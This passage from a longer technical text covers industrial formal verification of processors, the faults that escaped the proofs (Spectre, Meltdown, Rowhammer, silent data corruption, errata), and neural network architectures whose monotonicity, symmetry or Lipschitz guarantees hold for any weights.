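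Schubert reports that by 2003 nobody had found a design error in the parts of the chip that the team had verified. He also describes a difficult proof that when the processor cancels an instruction, the instruction disappears from a certain set of registers. The logic had a 20-stage pipeline with feedback, and the proof took about 12 person-quarters, or three person-years. With a newer tool, engineers needed five person-quarters to prove the same property for a later version of the chip, and 1.5 for the version after that.

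### Core i7

Intel used proof in addition to full testing on the Pentium 4. For the Core i7, launched in 2008, it replaced most of the testing of one large part of the processor, the execution cluster, with proof. A processor breaks each program instruction into simpler steps called microinstructions. The execution cluster does the computing for all of the Core i7's more than 2,700 microinstructions.

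Kaivola and colleagues proved the following for each microinstruction *op* and each port *p* through which it could enter:

*D* ∧ *D*<sub>E</sub> ∧ *D*<sub>I</sub> ⇒ *wb*(*p*) = *spec*(*op*, *src*(*p*)).

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". On the right, *src*(*p*) is the data that the microinstruction receives and *wb*(*p*) is the result it writes back. The formula means that, under certain conditions, the result matches the specification for this operation and this data. For a single operation on two 80-bit numbers, the formula covers 2<sup>160</sup> combinations of inputs.

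The conditions on the left are the proof's assumptions. *D* holds the basic conditions for executing the microinstruction. *D*<sub>I</sub> contains facts about the inside of the cluster, which the team proved using the roughly 800-part invariant described earlier. *D*<sub>E</sub> contains assumptions about the rest of the processor, which the team could not prove because it had not verified that part. Instead it turned them into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip, and these showed that many of the assumptions needed correcting. So the proofs still relied on testing wherever the cluster connected to the rest of the design.

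The team also proved that the cluster passed results correctly from one microinstruction to the next, and that stored values changed only when they were supposed to. The team finished some of this work only after Intel had sent the first version to the factory.

The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at any time. Kaivola and colleagues say that a team testing such a cluster would have been about the same size, perhaps slightly smaller. The team entirely dropped coverage-driven testing, usually the bulk of the work, in which engineers list interesting situations and run random tests until nearly all of them have occurred. Engineers still ran simple tests early on and a moderate number of harder ones. Three faults from this cluster reached silicon, fewer than from any other cluster. This is the team's own account, and the comparison is not controlled, because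 the clusters differ in more than how engineers checked them. But Intel kept using the method, which suggests that the company found the effort acceptable.

### Why it worked there

Arithmetic has unusually good specifications. Intel's manuals describe the processor's instructions, and an international standard defines the results of floating-point operations. O'Leary notes that designers specify most other parts of a processor in English text, tables and diagrams. Even for arithmetic, writing specifications for the microinstructions was much of the work, and the hardest ones to write were for internal operations missing from the manuals.

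The circuits also suited the method, because most execution units are self-contained pipelines and symbolic simulation could handle most microinstructions directly. Engineers had to split the problem into cases or stages for the exceptions, which included addition, multiplication, division, square roots and some new text-processing instructions. The team also left memory out of its model, except for the signals between memory and the cluster.

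Kaivola and colleagues also benefited from Intel's experience verifying floating-point circuits in several earlier processors. They could reuse code and what they call recipes, strategies that had already worked on similar circuits. Without a recipe, an engineer may have to solve a research problem before proving anything, and nobody can say how long that will take. Finding invariants and understanding why a decision diagram had become too large remained "something of a black art".

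Kaivola and colleagues found that engineers save little work by verifying a few blocks and skipping the tests for those blocks before expanding to others. Coverage-driven testing works partly by accident. Engineers try to cause every situation they can think of, and hope to also cause the ones they did not think of. If they stop testing the verified blocks, they lose some of this accidental coverage in the rest of the design. They therefore have to run nearly the same tests as before, as well as do the proof.

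Proof also looks unproductive when it is added to thorough testing, because the tests find most of the bugs first. The few that remain are in obscure corners, so a small proof effort finds nothing new and even a large one finds only a few more. This is roughly what happened on the Pentium 4. Proof replaced much of the testing only once the team verified everything the cluster's tests would have covered.

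### Avionics, servers and microcode

Many processors carry out complex instructions by running small programs, called microcode, that the manufacturer stores inside the chip. In 1993 and 1994, the aircraft electronics company Rockwell Collins and the research institute SRI International verified part of the microcode of the AAMP5, a processor designed for systems such as cockpit displays. The AAMP5 had about 500,000 transistors, compared with the Pentium's 3.1 million.

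*Formal Verification of the AAMP5 Microprocessor* (1995) defines correctness by comparing two views of the chip. A programmer sees a few registers and the memory, while the hardware has many more internal details. Let *A* be the function that hides these details. If *F* is an instruction as the manual describes it, and *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f<sub>n</sub>* are the steps of its microcode, the engineers had to prove that

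*F*(*A*(*s*)) = *A*(*f<sub>n</sub>*(…*f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*s*))…)).

Hiding the details of the chip's state after it runs the microcode gives the same result as hiding them first and then following the manual.

The engineers completed proofs for 11 of the 209 instructions. The work took 3,390 hours, or 308 hours per verified instruction. Writing, reviewing and correcting the two descriptions of the chip took about 2,270 of those hours. The team also spent 560 hours deciding what to prove and building the tools, and then 240 hours verifying the 11 instructions. Much of the work would therefore not have to be repeated for further instructions.

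The engineers also found two real errors while writing the descriptions, according to *The Formal Verification Used for the AAMP5 and AAMP-FV*. To see whether proof would find errors too, Rockwell Collins had planted two more without telling SRI where they were. SRI found both. One was a mistake the company itself had discovered only after making the first chips.

The two organisations then repeated the exercise on the AAMP-FV, a simpler design for the most safety-critical uses, which the company never manufactured. Miller (2012) reports in *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that they verified 57 instructions at 38 hours each, and concludes that a first attempt is a poor guide to how much work verification takes. That seems right, though the AAMP-FV also had only a fifth as many transistors as the AAMP5. For comparison, Intel's 20 person-years come to about 13 hours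 per microinstruction, assuming 1,800 hours per person-year. Microinstructions are much simpler than AAMP5 instructions, but Intel's figure also includes the work on control logic.

Miller sees a weakness in the AAMP5 project because the engineers verified a description they had written by hand for the proof tool, not the chip design itself. Intel's tools avoided this problem by working on models generated automatically from the RTL.

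IBM used proof on more parts of a chip. Paruthi's *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification* describes how engineers checked the floating-point arithmetic of the POWER7, an eight-core server processor, against a simpler reference model. They also used proof on error-correcting codes and on arbiters, the circuits that decide which component may use a shared resource next. For an arbiter, they could calculate the longest time a request might have to wait. IBM sometimes relied mostly or entirely on proof for such circuits. For questions about the whole system, such as whether its chips could end up waiting for each other forever, engineers used simplified models instead of the full design.

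IBM also went beyond the usual equivalence checking, which fails if an engineer adds a register. Its tool checks only whether two designs give the same outputs over time for the same inputs, so designers can move registers or switch off idle circuits. This takes much more computing, so IBM started with small blocks and moved on to larger ones, without re-examining the insides of blocks that had already passed. Paruthi says that formal verification found hundreds of bugs in the POWER7 project, many of them extremely difficult to find by other means, but gives no figure for the effort.

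Centaur Technology, which designed PC-compatible processors, connected proofs about microcode to proofs about hardware. As Davis, Slobodova and Swords explain in *Microcode Verification*, their team had already proved that many microinstructions met their specifications. It then used the same specifications to define what each step of a microcode program does. An error in a microinstruction's hardware would therefore show up in the hardware proof, and an error in the program would show up in the microcode proof.

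The engineers split each program into blocks, proved what each block did and combined the results. One program divided a 128-bit number by a 64-bit number in 54 instructions, and its proof had 11 parts. Another had about 800 lines and unpacked compressed data when the processor started up. Its proof had around 50 parts, and the engineers had to keep updating it because the program kept changing. There were still gaps between the microcode model and the hardware. The model assumed that steps happen one after another, whereas the hardware reorders them to save time. Davis and colleagues describe their model as "far from being completely verified".

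### What chip makers prove now

According to Seger, by 2015 Intel was routinely verifying all of the more than 3,000 microinstructions in the execution cluster. O'Leary wrote a year later that the company applied such proofs to virtually all of the arithmetic circuits in its processors and graphics units. Engineers were working on tens of designs at once, with over a million lines of specifications and proof scripts. Many of the proofs were derived from those for the Pentium 4, and O'Leary considered the cost of verifying a circuit again more important than the initial cost.

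Chip makers have published less about their newest designs, but the practice has continued. Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022), in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation*, say that symbolic simulation has been Intel's main method for verifying the execution engines of its Core processors for over twenty years. After researchers showed that attackers could steal data through side effects of a processor's operation, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) also used symbolic simulation to look for such leaks in the execution cluster, and found some previously unknown potential ones.

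In 2025, Swords and Chau presented *Robust, End-to-end Correctness Proofs of Industrial Divide and Square Root RTL Designs*, so engineers can now fully verify division, the operation that went wrong in the Pentium. AMD's Zen 6 processor has its own lead engineer for formal verification, who works on high-risk parts of the design and is introducing the methods to teams around the world, according to Tessolve's *Formal Methods at the Silicon Frontier*. AI agents have also begun to do some of this work. In *QiMeng-TheoremV* (2026), they proved that finished floating-point and matrix unit designs matched their reference models.

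Most bugs are outside the parts of the processor where these proofs succeeded. Tech Design Forums' *Arm Cortex-A processor team focuses on formal* reports that formal verification became Arm's main way of checking floating-point units, but that nearly two-thirds of the bugs one processor team had tracked since the end of 2015 were in the memory system, and another 20 per cent or so were in the logic that fetches instructions. The memory system was also the largest source of hardware bugs in the Pentium 4, and Intel left it out of its Core i7 model. Seger lists the obstacles to going further: engineers find it hard to specify control logic accurately, designs grow faster than the tools' capacity, and small changes to a circuit can invalidate the way engineers have divided up a proof.

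Arm has also tried to check whole processors against the definition of their instruction set. Its engineers obtained only bounded proofs, which rule out errors within a certain number of clock ticks, and they left out exceptions and the memory management unit. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) attributes these limits to the complexity of Arm's processors. It reports complete proofs for the much smaller CHERIoT-Ibex, though the researchers had to devise internal invariants to obtain them. Bounded proofs are still useful for finding bugs. By 2016, Arm's engineers had applied their method to eight processors and found bugs in all of them.

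| Part | Property | Method | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4: arithmetic, instruction decoding, some control logic | Results and behaviour match the specifications | Symbolic simulation, model checking, theorem proving | Over 10,000 proofs; 12 person-quarters for one hard property | Just over 100 of 7,855 bugs, about 20 of which other checks would probably have missed |
| Core i7: execution cluster | Each of over 2,700 microinstructions writes back the specified result | Symbolic simulation, invariants | About 20 person-years | Replaced coverage-driven testing; fewest faults in silicon of any cluster |
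| AAMP5: microcode for 11 instructions | Microcode has the effect described in the manual | Theorem proving on a handwritten model | 308 hours per instruction | Two real errors found while writing specifications, two planted errors found by proof |
| AAMP-FV: microcode for 57 instructions | Same as AAMP5 | Same as AAMP5 | 38 hours per instruction | Much lower cost on a simpler design |
| POWER7: floating-point arithmetic, arbiters, error correction and other blocks | Blocks match reference models or stated properties; revised designs behave like the originals | Model checking, equivalence checking over time | Not reported | Hundreds of bugs found |
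| Centaur: two microcode programs | Each program changes the processor's state as specified | Theorem proving and symbolic simulation, linked to hardware proofs | Not reported | Both programs proved; much of the processor model still unverified |

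## Which faults got past the proofs?

Proofs about processors have sometimes missed faults because the specification was wrong, the engineers had not finished the proof, or two parts of the chip followed a shared agreement that was mistaken. In other cases, nobody had specified the property that mattered, or the physical chip did not behave like the model. But many of the faults that chip makers publish involve parts of the processor that engineers rarely try to prove correct.

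### Five faults in the Core i7

Engineers call a design fault an escape if verification misses it and it reaches manufactured silicon. Three faults escaped from the Core i7's execution cluster, the part that Intel verified mainly by proof. The proof work also missed two others, which simulations of the whole chip caught before manufacture. Kaivola and colleagues describe all five:

| Fault | Where it appeared | Cause |
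|---|---|---|
| The chip signalled an event incorrectly when one unit passed the value "minus infinity" directly to a floating-point store | Silicon | Incomplete specification |
| When two threads sent a mode setting at the same moment, the chip stored one thread's setting for both | Silicon | Proof not yet done |
| Certain memory accesses produced the wrong type of error report | Silicon | Faulty protocol between two clusters |
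| The chip marked some exact results as inexact | Whole-chip simulation | Specification and RTL both out of date |
| Reading a stored constant corrupted the result of the next comparison | Whole-chip simulation | Proof not yet done |

Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five faults to incorrect specifications and two to unfinished work. None involved a completed proof for a circuit that violated its specification.

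The first fault got past the proofs because the specification treated the event as a "don't care", meaning the circuit could signal it or not. Specifications need some don't-cares because Intel's manuals leave certain results undefined. But older software may depend on what earlier chips did in those cases, so the real requirement can be stricter than the manual. Kaivola and colleagues found that deciding what to treat as a don't-care was the largest systematic problem in specifying microinstructions.

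For the exact results, engineers had carried over both the RTL and the specification from an earlier project, and neither included an intended change. A proof compares two descriptions, so it can't reveal a mistake that they share. Reuse can spread mistakes widely. *ReFuzz* (2025) reports a bug in three open-source processors that wrongly counted certain instructions as completed. All three used the same module. If their designers had also shared a specification with the same mistake, all three processors would have passed a proof.

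The wrong error report came from a fault in the protocol between the execution cluster and the memory cluster. The execution cluster followed the protocol correctly, but the protocol did not produce the error that the instruction set requires. Kaivola and colleagues count this as a specification error. No proof about the execution cluster alone could have found it, because the cluster behaved as its designers had agreed.

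According to Kaivola and colleagues, automatically checking the formal specifications against the reference model used in simulation would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors. Different people wrote the specifications and the model for different purposes, so the two were less likely to contain the same mistakes. The other two faults got through because the team was still working out its methods for control logic while doing the proofs. Even so, fewer faults escaped detection in this cluster than in any other part of the chip.

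### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that let a program read data the processor was supposed to keep from it. Both exploit the way fast processors work ahead. When a program has to wait for data before it can choose between two branches, the processor guesses a branch and starts running it. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and the program continues as if the guess had never been made.

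Suppose some trusted code reads item *i* of a list, but only if *i* is less than the length of the list. It then uses the item to choose one of 256 entries in a table that the attacker can also read. A Spectre attack on this code could work as follows:

1. The attacker supplies valid values of *i* many times, so the processor learns to expect that the length test will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies a value of *i* far past the end of the list, where there is a secret byte, say 83.
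3. The processor guesses that the test will succeed, reads the secret and fetches entry 83 of the table.
4. The processor discovers its mistake and discards both values. But entry 83 stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries. Reading from main memory might take 100 ns and reading from the cache only a few, so the fast entry reveals that the secret is 83.

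In Meltdown, the attacker's own program tries to read forbidden data directly. The processor passes the data to later instructions before the failed permission check stops the program, and those instructions can then leave a trace in the cache in the same way.

In both attacks, every register and memory location ends up with the value that the manual prescribes. A proof that the processor computes the right results would therefore still succeed. Secrecy is a different kind of property. Let *x* be everything the attacker is allowed to know, *k* a secret, and *T*(*x*, *k*) everything the attacker can observe, including timing. The secret is safe if

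*T*(*x*, *k*) = *T*(*x*, *k*′)

for every pair of possible secrets *k* and *k*′. This compares two runs of the processor, whereas the Core i7 proofs compared the result of each operation with its specification. Processor manuals generally defined what instructions compute and made no such promise about timing. MITRE, an organisation that maintains a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, writes that leaks of this kind "might violate users' expectations", which is a good description of a property that nobody had written down.

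Meltdown also involved a don't-care. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) explains that the specification of a load, an instruction that fetches data from memory, probably has two cases. If the load is allowed, it must return the contents of memory. If it isn't, it may return any value, including the secret, because the program should never see the result. Engineers can't require the contents of memory in both cases, since processors often stop a forbidden load before the data arrives. Specifying a dummy value such as zero for forbidden loads would have blocked this kind of leak.

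### Intel's search for leaks

Bar Kama and Kaivola then looked for similar problems in the execution cluster of a later Core processor. The cluster can't tell which data is secret, so they treated everything except an operation's own inputs as secret. For each microinstruction *u*, they required that there be some function *f<sub>u</sub>* such that

*wb* = *f<sub>u</sub>*(*src*),

where *src* and *wb* are the microinstruction's inputs and result, as in the Core i7 proofs. They did not have to say what the function was. This made the property useful for results that the specification left undefined.

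Such a result can leak data because designers switch off the clock in idle parts of a circuit. Suppose a 16-bit operation leaves the bits 00100001 in the upper half of an internal register. The next operation is 8-bit and needs only the lower half, so the clock for the upper half stays off. The 8-bit result is correct, but the upper half of the output still carries 00100001 from the previous operation. The proof succeeds if the specification ignores the upper half.

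Symbolic simulation made these leaks easy to detect, because every symbol is named for its source. If the formula for a result contains only the names of the operation's own inputs, the result can't depend on anything else. If the formula contains another name or an X, an engineer has to trace where that came from and decide whether the leak could really happen. An ordinary simulator could not expose leaks this way, because a 1 left over from another operation looks the same as any other 1.

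The cluster had about 5,000 microinstructions, and Bar Kama and Kaivola examined the roughly 2,000 that write to its main result buses. Of these, 89.4 per cent had completely specified results, so the existing correctness proofs already ruled out leaks of this kind. Most of the rest passed the new check, but about 44, or 2.2 per cent of the 2,000, failed it. The engineers found the first real potential leak in less than a month and several more within about two months. All were previously unknown, and Intel dealt with them before the product shipped. Engineers could reproduce every one in ordinary simulation, but no test had caught them because the tests, like the proofs, ignored don't-care results.

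This is encouraging because proving a new property took little extra work once the engineers knew what to look for. But the property is much weaker than full secrecy. It covers the values that leave one cluster, not how long operations take, and the parts of the processor mainly responsible for Meltdown were outside that cluster. The engineers also left out the shortcuts that pass results directly from one operation to another.

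Researchers have kept finding leaks in other places. According to *MDS*, a website about a later group of attacks, Intel's ninth-generation processors had hardware fixes for Meltdown but were more vulnerable than older chips to some of the new attacks. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) shows that Intel processors also guess which way branches within microcode will go. A model that runs microcode strictly one step at a time, like Centaur's, leaves out this behaviour. In September 2026, researchers disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a new form of Spectre that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it targets programs that generate code while running, including those in web browsers and operating-system kernels.

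### Rowhammer

Proofs about RTL treat a stored bit as a 0 or a 1 that stays the same until the circuit changes it. Main memory only approximates this. It stores each bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second. The cells are in rows, and opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows next to it. In an effect called Rowhammer, a program that opens the same row often enough between refreshes can flip bits in a neighbouring row, even if it has no permission to write there.

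When researchers first tested memory chips for Rowhammer, more than 80 per cent were vulnerable. Memory makers added protections, and servers use extra bits to detect and correct errors. But in 2025, researchers flipped bits in server memory with all of its error correction switched on. They used the flips to alter a key for checking digital signatures, and the server then accepted signatures that did not match the original key.

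A proof that one program can't change another's data assumes that memory keeps what programs write to it. seL4's proofs depend on the same assumption. Rowhammer lets an attacker choose when this assumption fails, even though the attacking program only reads its own memory and the processor executes every instruction correctly.

### Processors that miscalculate

Some individual processors give wrong answers even though their design is correct. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook engineers traced errors in one application to particular instructions on a faulty processor. They call such errors silent because the computer produces a wrong result without crashing or giving a warning. Facebook then tested hundreds of thousands of machines for them.

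Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 in every million computing chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The industry's target is 100 to 500 per million. About 1,000 per million produce silent errors, with estimates ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine. Newer machines are not clearly better, although Google has had more time to find defects in the older ones.

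Faulty chips fail only occasionally. In Google's tests, their median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. At that rate, a fleet of a million processors with 1,000 faulty ones would produce about 20 wrong outputs a day if ordinary software triggered the defects as often as the tests did. Google measured a similar rate on faulty AI accelerators during model training.

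Many of these defects probably just make a signal slightly late. *Silent Data Corruptions in Computing* (Macieira, Gurumurthy and colleagues) explains that such a delay is harmless if the signal has time to spare. In the earlier timing example, the slowest route had 0.06 ns to spare. A defect that adds 0.03 ns there would have no effect, but one that adds 0.08 ns could make the flip-flop store the wrong bit. Static timing analysis would still be right about the design, because it uses the delays of a healthy chip.

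Scan chains and other factory tests can miss these defects because the factory keeps voltage and temperature steady, while the delays often matter only under particular combinations of voltage, temperature and workload. Some of the delays also get worse with use. Mitra and colleagues add that manufacturers can rarely afford to test a chip for more than several minutes. On one type of Google server, testing between installation and first use found only 12 per cent of the defective machines, and Google found the rest after they were in use.

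In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) made such defects easier to find by having ordinary programs execute instructions twice and compare the results. This works because a defective processor can produce different results for the same instruction with the same inputs, depending on what else it has been doing. They tried the method on more than 3,000 Google servers that were known or suspected to be faulty, and analysed 100 in which their tests detected defects. Only one of the 100 produced errors when a test ran a single instruction, while the others produced them only during longer sequences, sometimes whole programs.

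The Core i7 theorem states that each result depends only on the operation and its inputs, which is no longer true on these servers. Proving the design again would not reveal the problem, because the defect is in one copy of the chip.

### What the published faults have in common

Chip makers publish lists, called errata, of known design faults in products they have sold. The lists are long even for processors in which much of the circuitry has been proved correct. Intel proved the correctness of almost all the data-processing circuits in the Core 2's execution cluster, and its errata document for the Core 2 Duo family listed 129 bugs.

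*RemembERR* (2022), a database from ETH Zurich, collects the errata that Intel published for its Core processors and AMD published for its processors between 2008 and 2022. Many of the 2,563 original entries described the same fault in several products. After the researchers merged the duplicates, 1,128 remained, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Some faults had survived for 11 generations of processors.

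According to *RemembERR*, 49 per cent of the faults need at least two different kinds of trigger. This makes them hard to find by testing. With 100 conditions that might matter, a tester can try each one separately in 100 tests, but there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Order and timing may matter too, which adds many more cases.

The most common triggers were changes to the processor's configuration registers, transitions between power states, and throttling, in which the processor slows down to save power or avoid overheating. More than two-thirds of the faults occurred in virtual machines, which let several operating systems share a computer, or required a special processor mode for system management. *ISAAC* (2025) examines one fault in an Intel processor and one in an AMD processor, and finds that both involved subtle interactions between control logic, privilege modes and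 rarely used instructions.

The faults that got past the proofs are mostly outside the parts that chip makers usually prove correct. Power management and virtual machines, for example, involve many parts at once and depend on a long history of events. They are also harder to specify than arithmetic.

The same kind of fault still reaches products. In December 2026, tl;dr daily news' *Intel Confirms Unfixable Hyper-Threading Flaw in Alder, Raptor, and Meteor Lake CPUs* reported a fault in three families of Intel processors. The fault is in Hyper-Threading, which lets one processor core run two threads at once. Among older faults, *RemembERR* found no suggested workaround for 35.9 per cent of Intel's errata and 28.1 per cent of AMD's. This is one reason why some researchers propose adding small circuits that check for errors while the chip runs.

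The database classifies faults by their triggers, circumstances and effects, not by how engineers had verified the circuit, so it can't show how often proof fails. It also contains only faults that somebody noticed and the company chose to publish. But the pattern matches the reports from Intel and Arm, where most of the bugs were also outside arithmetic.

### A survey of chip projects

A recent industry survey might suggest that verification in general is failing. Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and verifying chips, runs the survey with Wilson Research Group. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of respondents working on chips reported first-silicon success in 2026, compared with 14.4 per cent in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of a chip was good enough for production. Respondents also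 said that verification took 49 per cent of project time on average, according to Verification Academy, the company's training site.

The drop is large, but the sample is modest. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on chips and the rest on reprogrammable devices, so five per cent of the chip group is 16 people. Siemens also has a commercial interest in the subject, since companies worried about verification are likely to buy more tools for it.

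Comparisons with results from before 2024 are less reliable because that year the survey stopped recruiting from industry mailing lists and began to use a company that supplies participants. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent. The warning applies to the first-silicon success rates of 32 per cent for 2020 and 24 per cent for 2022 that Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, which would make the fall since then look steady and dramatic. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is better because both surveys recruited people in the same way, although unusually many people skipped certain questions in 2024.

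Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, writes that it does not establish a cause. Logic errors remain a major reason for making a new version of a chip, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, clocks, timing, safety and security. Foster suspects that chips have become a different kind of product, with more processors and software whose interactions are hard to check. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail when its parts work together, even if every block is correct and every formal property passes.

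The survey counts whole chips, so a single fault in a power controller makes a project count as a failure, even if engineers have proved all of the chip's arithmetic. The Core i7 would probably have counted as a failure too, because Intel had to fix the three escapes from its execution cluster, among other faults, before production. Testing whether proof fails where engineers use it would require comparing proved and unproved parts of the same chips. Intel's count of escapes by cluster is a rough version of that comparison, and it favours proof.

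## Which properties can an architecture guarantee whatever its weights?

Some network structures have a property for every setting of their weights, so training cannot break it. They are the closest thing in machine learning to chip makers' design rules. The clamp on the valve is one such structure. Others make the output rise whenever an input rises, limit how fast the output can change, keep it within fixed bounds or force it to follow a grammar. Some of these guarantees have almost no drawbacks, while others greatly reduce the network's accuracy.

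### Bounded and increasing outputs

The clamp is cheap to compute but can stall training. If the network produces *z* = 500, the valve stays at 100 per cent after any small change to the weights, so no small change reduces the error. Designers often use a smooth curve instead:

*y* = 100 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

The result always lies between 0 and 100, and the curve is never quite flat. But its slope falls from 25 at *z* = 0 to about 0.005 at *z* = 10, so training can still be very slow near *z* = 10.

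Suppose the engineer also wants the valve never to close further when a sensor reading rises. Functions with this property are called monotone. The engineer can guarantee it by using only weights that are zero or positive. In the layer *h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*), a rise in any part of *x* then cannot lower any part of *Wx* + *b*, and the ReLU never turns a rise into a fall, so no part of *h* falls. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to the valve. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this proof for a network with one input, and keeps each weight from going negative by training a number *v* freely and using *v*² as the weight.

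The idea goes back at least to 1993, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026). In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain that penalties during training are weaker because they usually apply only to the training examples, so the network may break the rule elsewhere.

A network that combines non-negative weights with ReLUs can get steeper as its input rises, but never flatter. If the valve opens by 10 points when the pressure goes from 1 to 2 bar, it has to open by at least another 10 points from 2 to 3 bar. Until it reaches the clamp, it cannot open quickly at first and then more slowly. Older designs avoided this restriction with S-shaped functions, which are flat at both ends and slow down training.

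Sartor and colleagues prove that it is enough to use max(0, *z*) in one layer and min(0, *z*) in the next. Together, these layers can compute max(0, 1 + min(0, *z*)), which is 0 when *z* is below −1, 1 when *z* is above 0, and rises linearly in between. With enough of these steps in the right places, a network with three hidden layers can fit any finite set of points that an increasing function could pass through, so the restriction excludes little besides functions that are not increasing.

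Monotonicity also means that other checks take little computation. The engineer can find the widest opening for any readings within certain ranges by running the network once, with every sensor at the top of its range. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes an architecture for safety certification that takes the minimum of several increasing branches, and this minimum is also increasing.

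### Symmetry

A network that looks for cracks in photographs of a pipe should respond in the same way wherever the crack appears. A network is equivariant if changing the input in a certain way changes the output in the corresponding way:

*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*),

where *g* might shift the picture ten pixels to the right. Convolutional networks have this property for shifts because they apply the same weights to every patch of the picture. If the crack moves ten pixels, the patch that responds to it also moves ten pixels. This holds for any weights, except near the edges of the picture.

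Cohen and Welling showed in 2016 how to build other symmetries, such as rotations, into a network's layers. A cruder method, which works with any network, is to run the network on a picture in all four quarter-turn positions and average the scores. Giving the picture a quarter turn only changes the order of the four scores, so the average stays the same. This takes four runs instead of one, and the average can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. If the direction of a crack matters, this symmetry is the wrong choice, and training can't correct that.

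### Limited sensitivity

Someone who knows an image classifier's weights can often change its answer by altering a picture so slightly that people see no difference. Designers can prevent this for small enough changes by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A function *F* is *L*-Lipschitz if

|*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)| ≤ *L*|*x* − *x*′|

for every pair of inputs, where the bars measure ordinary (Euclidean) distance. The output never moves more than *L* times as far as the input.

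If one layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together can stretch them by at most 6. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a limit for the whole network, but it is usually too high to be useful. For 50 layers that can each double a distance, the limit is 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Like static timing analysis, this estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the worst case at every step, when a difference that one layer stretches as much as possible may hardly grow in the next.

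Designers therefore build networks from layers that never stretch distances at all, which are called 1-Lipschitz. ReLUs already qualify. For the weights, designers mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. One is to let training adjust a matrix *θ* freely and use

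*W* = exp(*θ* − *θ*<sup>T</sup>)

as the weights, where *θ*<sup>T</sup> is *θ* with its rows and columns swapped. In the two-by-two case, if the numbers in *θ* are *p* and *q* in the first row and *r* and *s* in the second, *W* is a rotation by the angle *r* − *q*. Training can choose any four numbers, and the layer will still only rotate its input. Other methods change the training step itself so that it always moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. Adding a penalty for matrices that are not orthogonal only brings them close, so it gives no strict guarantee.

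A known limit on sensitivity yields a guarantee for each picture. A classifier gives every label a score, called a logit, and picks the label with the highest. Suppose "cat" is ahead of "dog", the runner-up, by a margin *m*. For "dog" to catch up, the cat score has to fall by some amount *a* and the dog score has to rise by some amount *b*, with *a* + *b* = *m*. The scores then move a distance of √(*a*² + *b*²), which is smallest when *a* and *b* are both *m*/2. That gives *m*/√2. If all the logits together are *L*-Lipschitz, the input has to move at least 1/*L* times as far. The label therefore can't change within a radius of

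*m* / (√2·*L*).

With *L* = 1 and a margin of 0.71, the radius is about 0.50. The network calculates the margin anyway, so this guarantee needs no solver and almost no extra computing. (It is a theorem about exact numbers, and computers round.)

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose margin of 10.2 on one picture disappeared when they moved the picture a distance of only about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 for the same picture.

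The guarantee covers only small changes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If they range from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.50 covers changing every number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the usual 256 brightness levels. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel can change it by much more than that.

The guarantee also does not make the label correct. Brau and colleagues stress that if the network is confidently wrong about a picture, it will also be wrong about every picture within the radius. For example, a network that labels every picture "cat" has an unlimited radius, but it is wrong about every picture that does not show a cat.

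### What limited sensitivity costs

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results so far for 1-Lipschitz networks. The table below shows its results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A picture counts as certified if the network labels it correctly and its guaranteed radius is at least the size shown.

| Network | Correct | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
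|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, a design from 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Larger LipNeXt, trained with extra AI-generated pictures | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, their largest network had two billion weights. It labelled 57.0 per cent of the photographs correctly, and 41.2 per cent were certified at a radius of 0.14. A separate network, trained for a radius of 1, labelled 41.0 per cent correctly and had 22.4 per cent certified at that radius.

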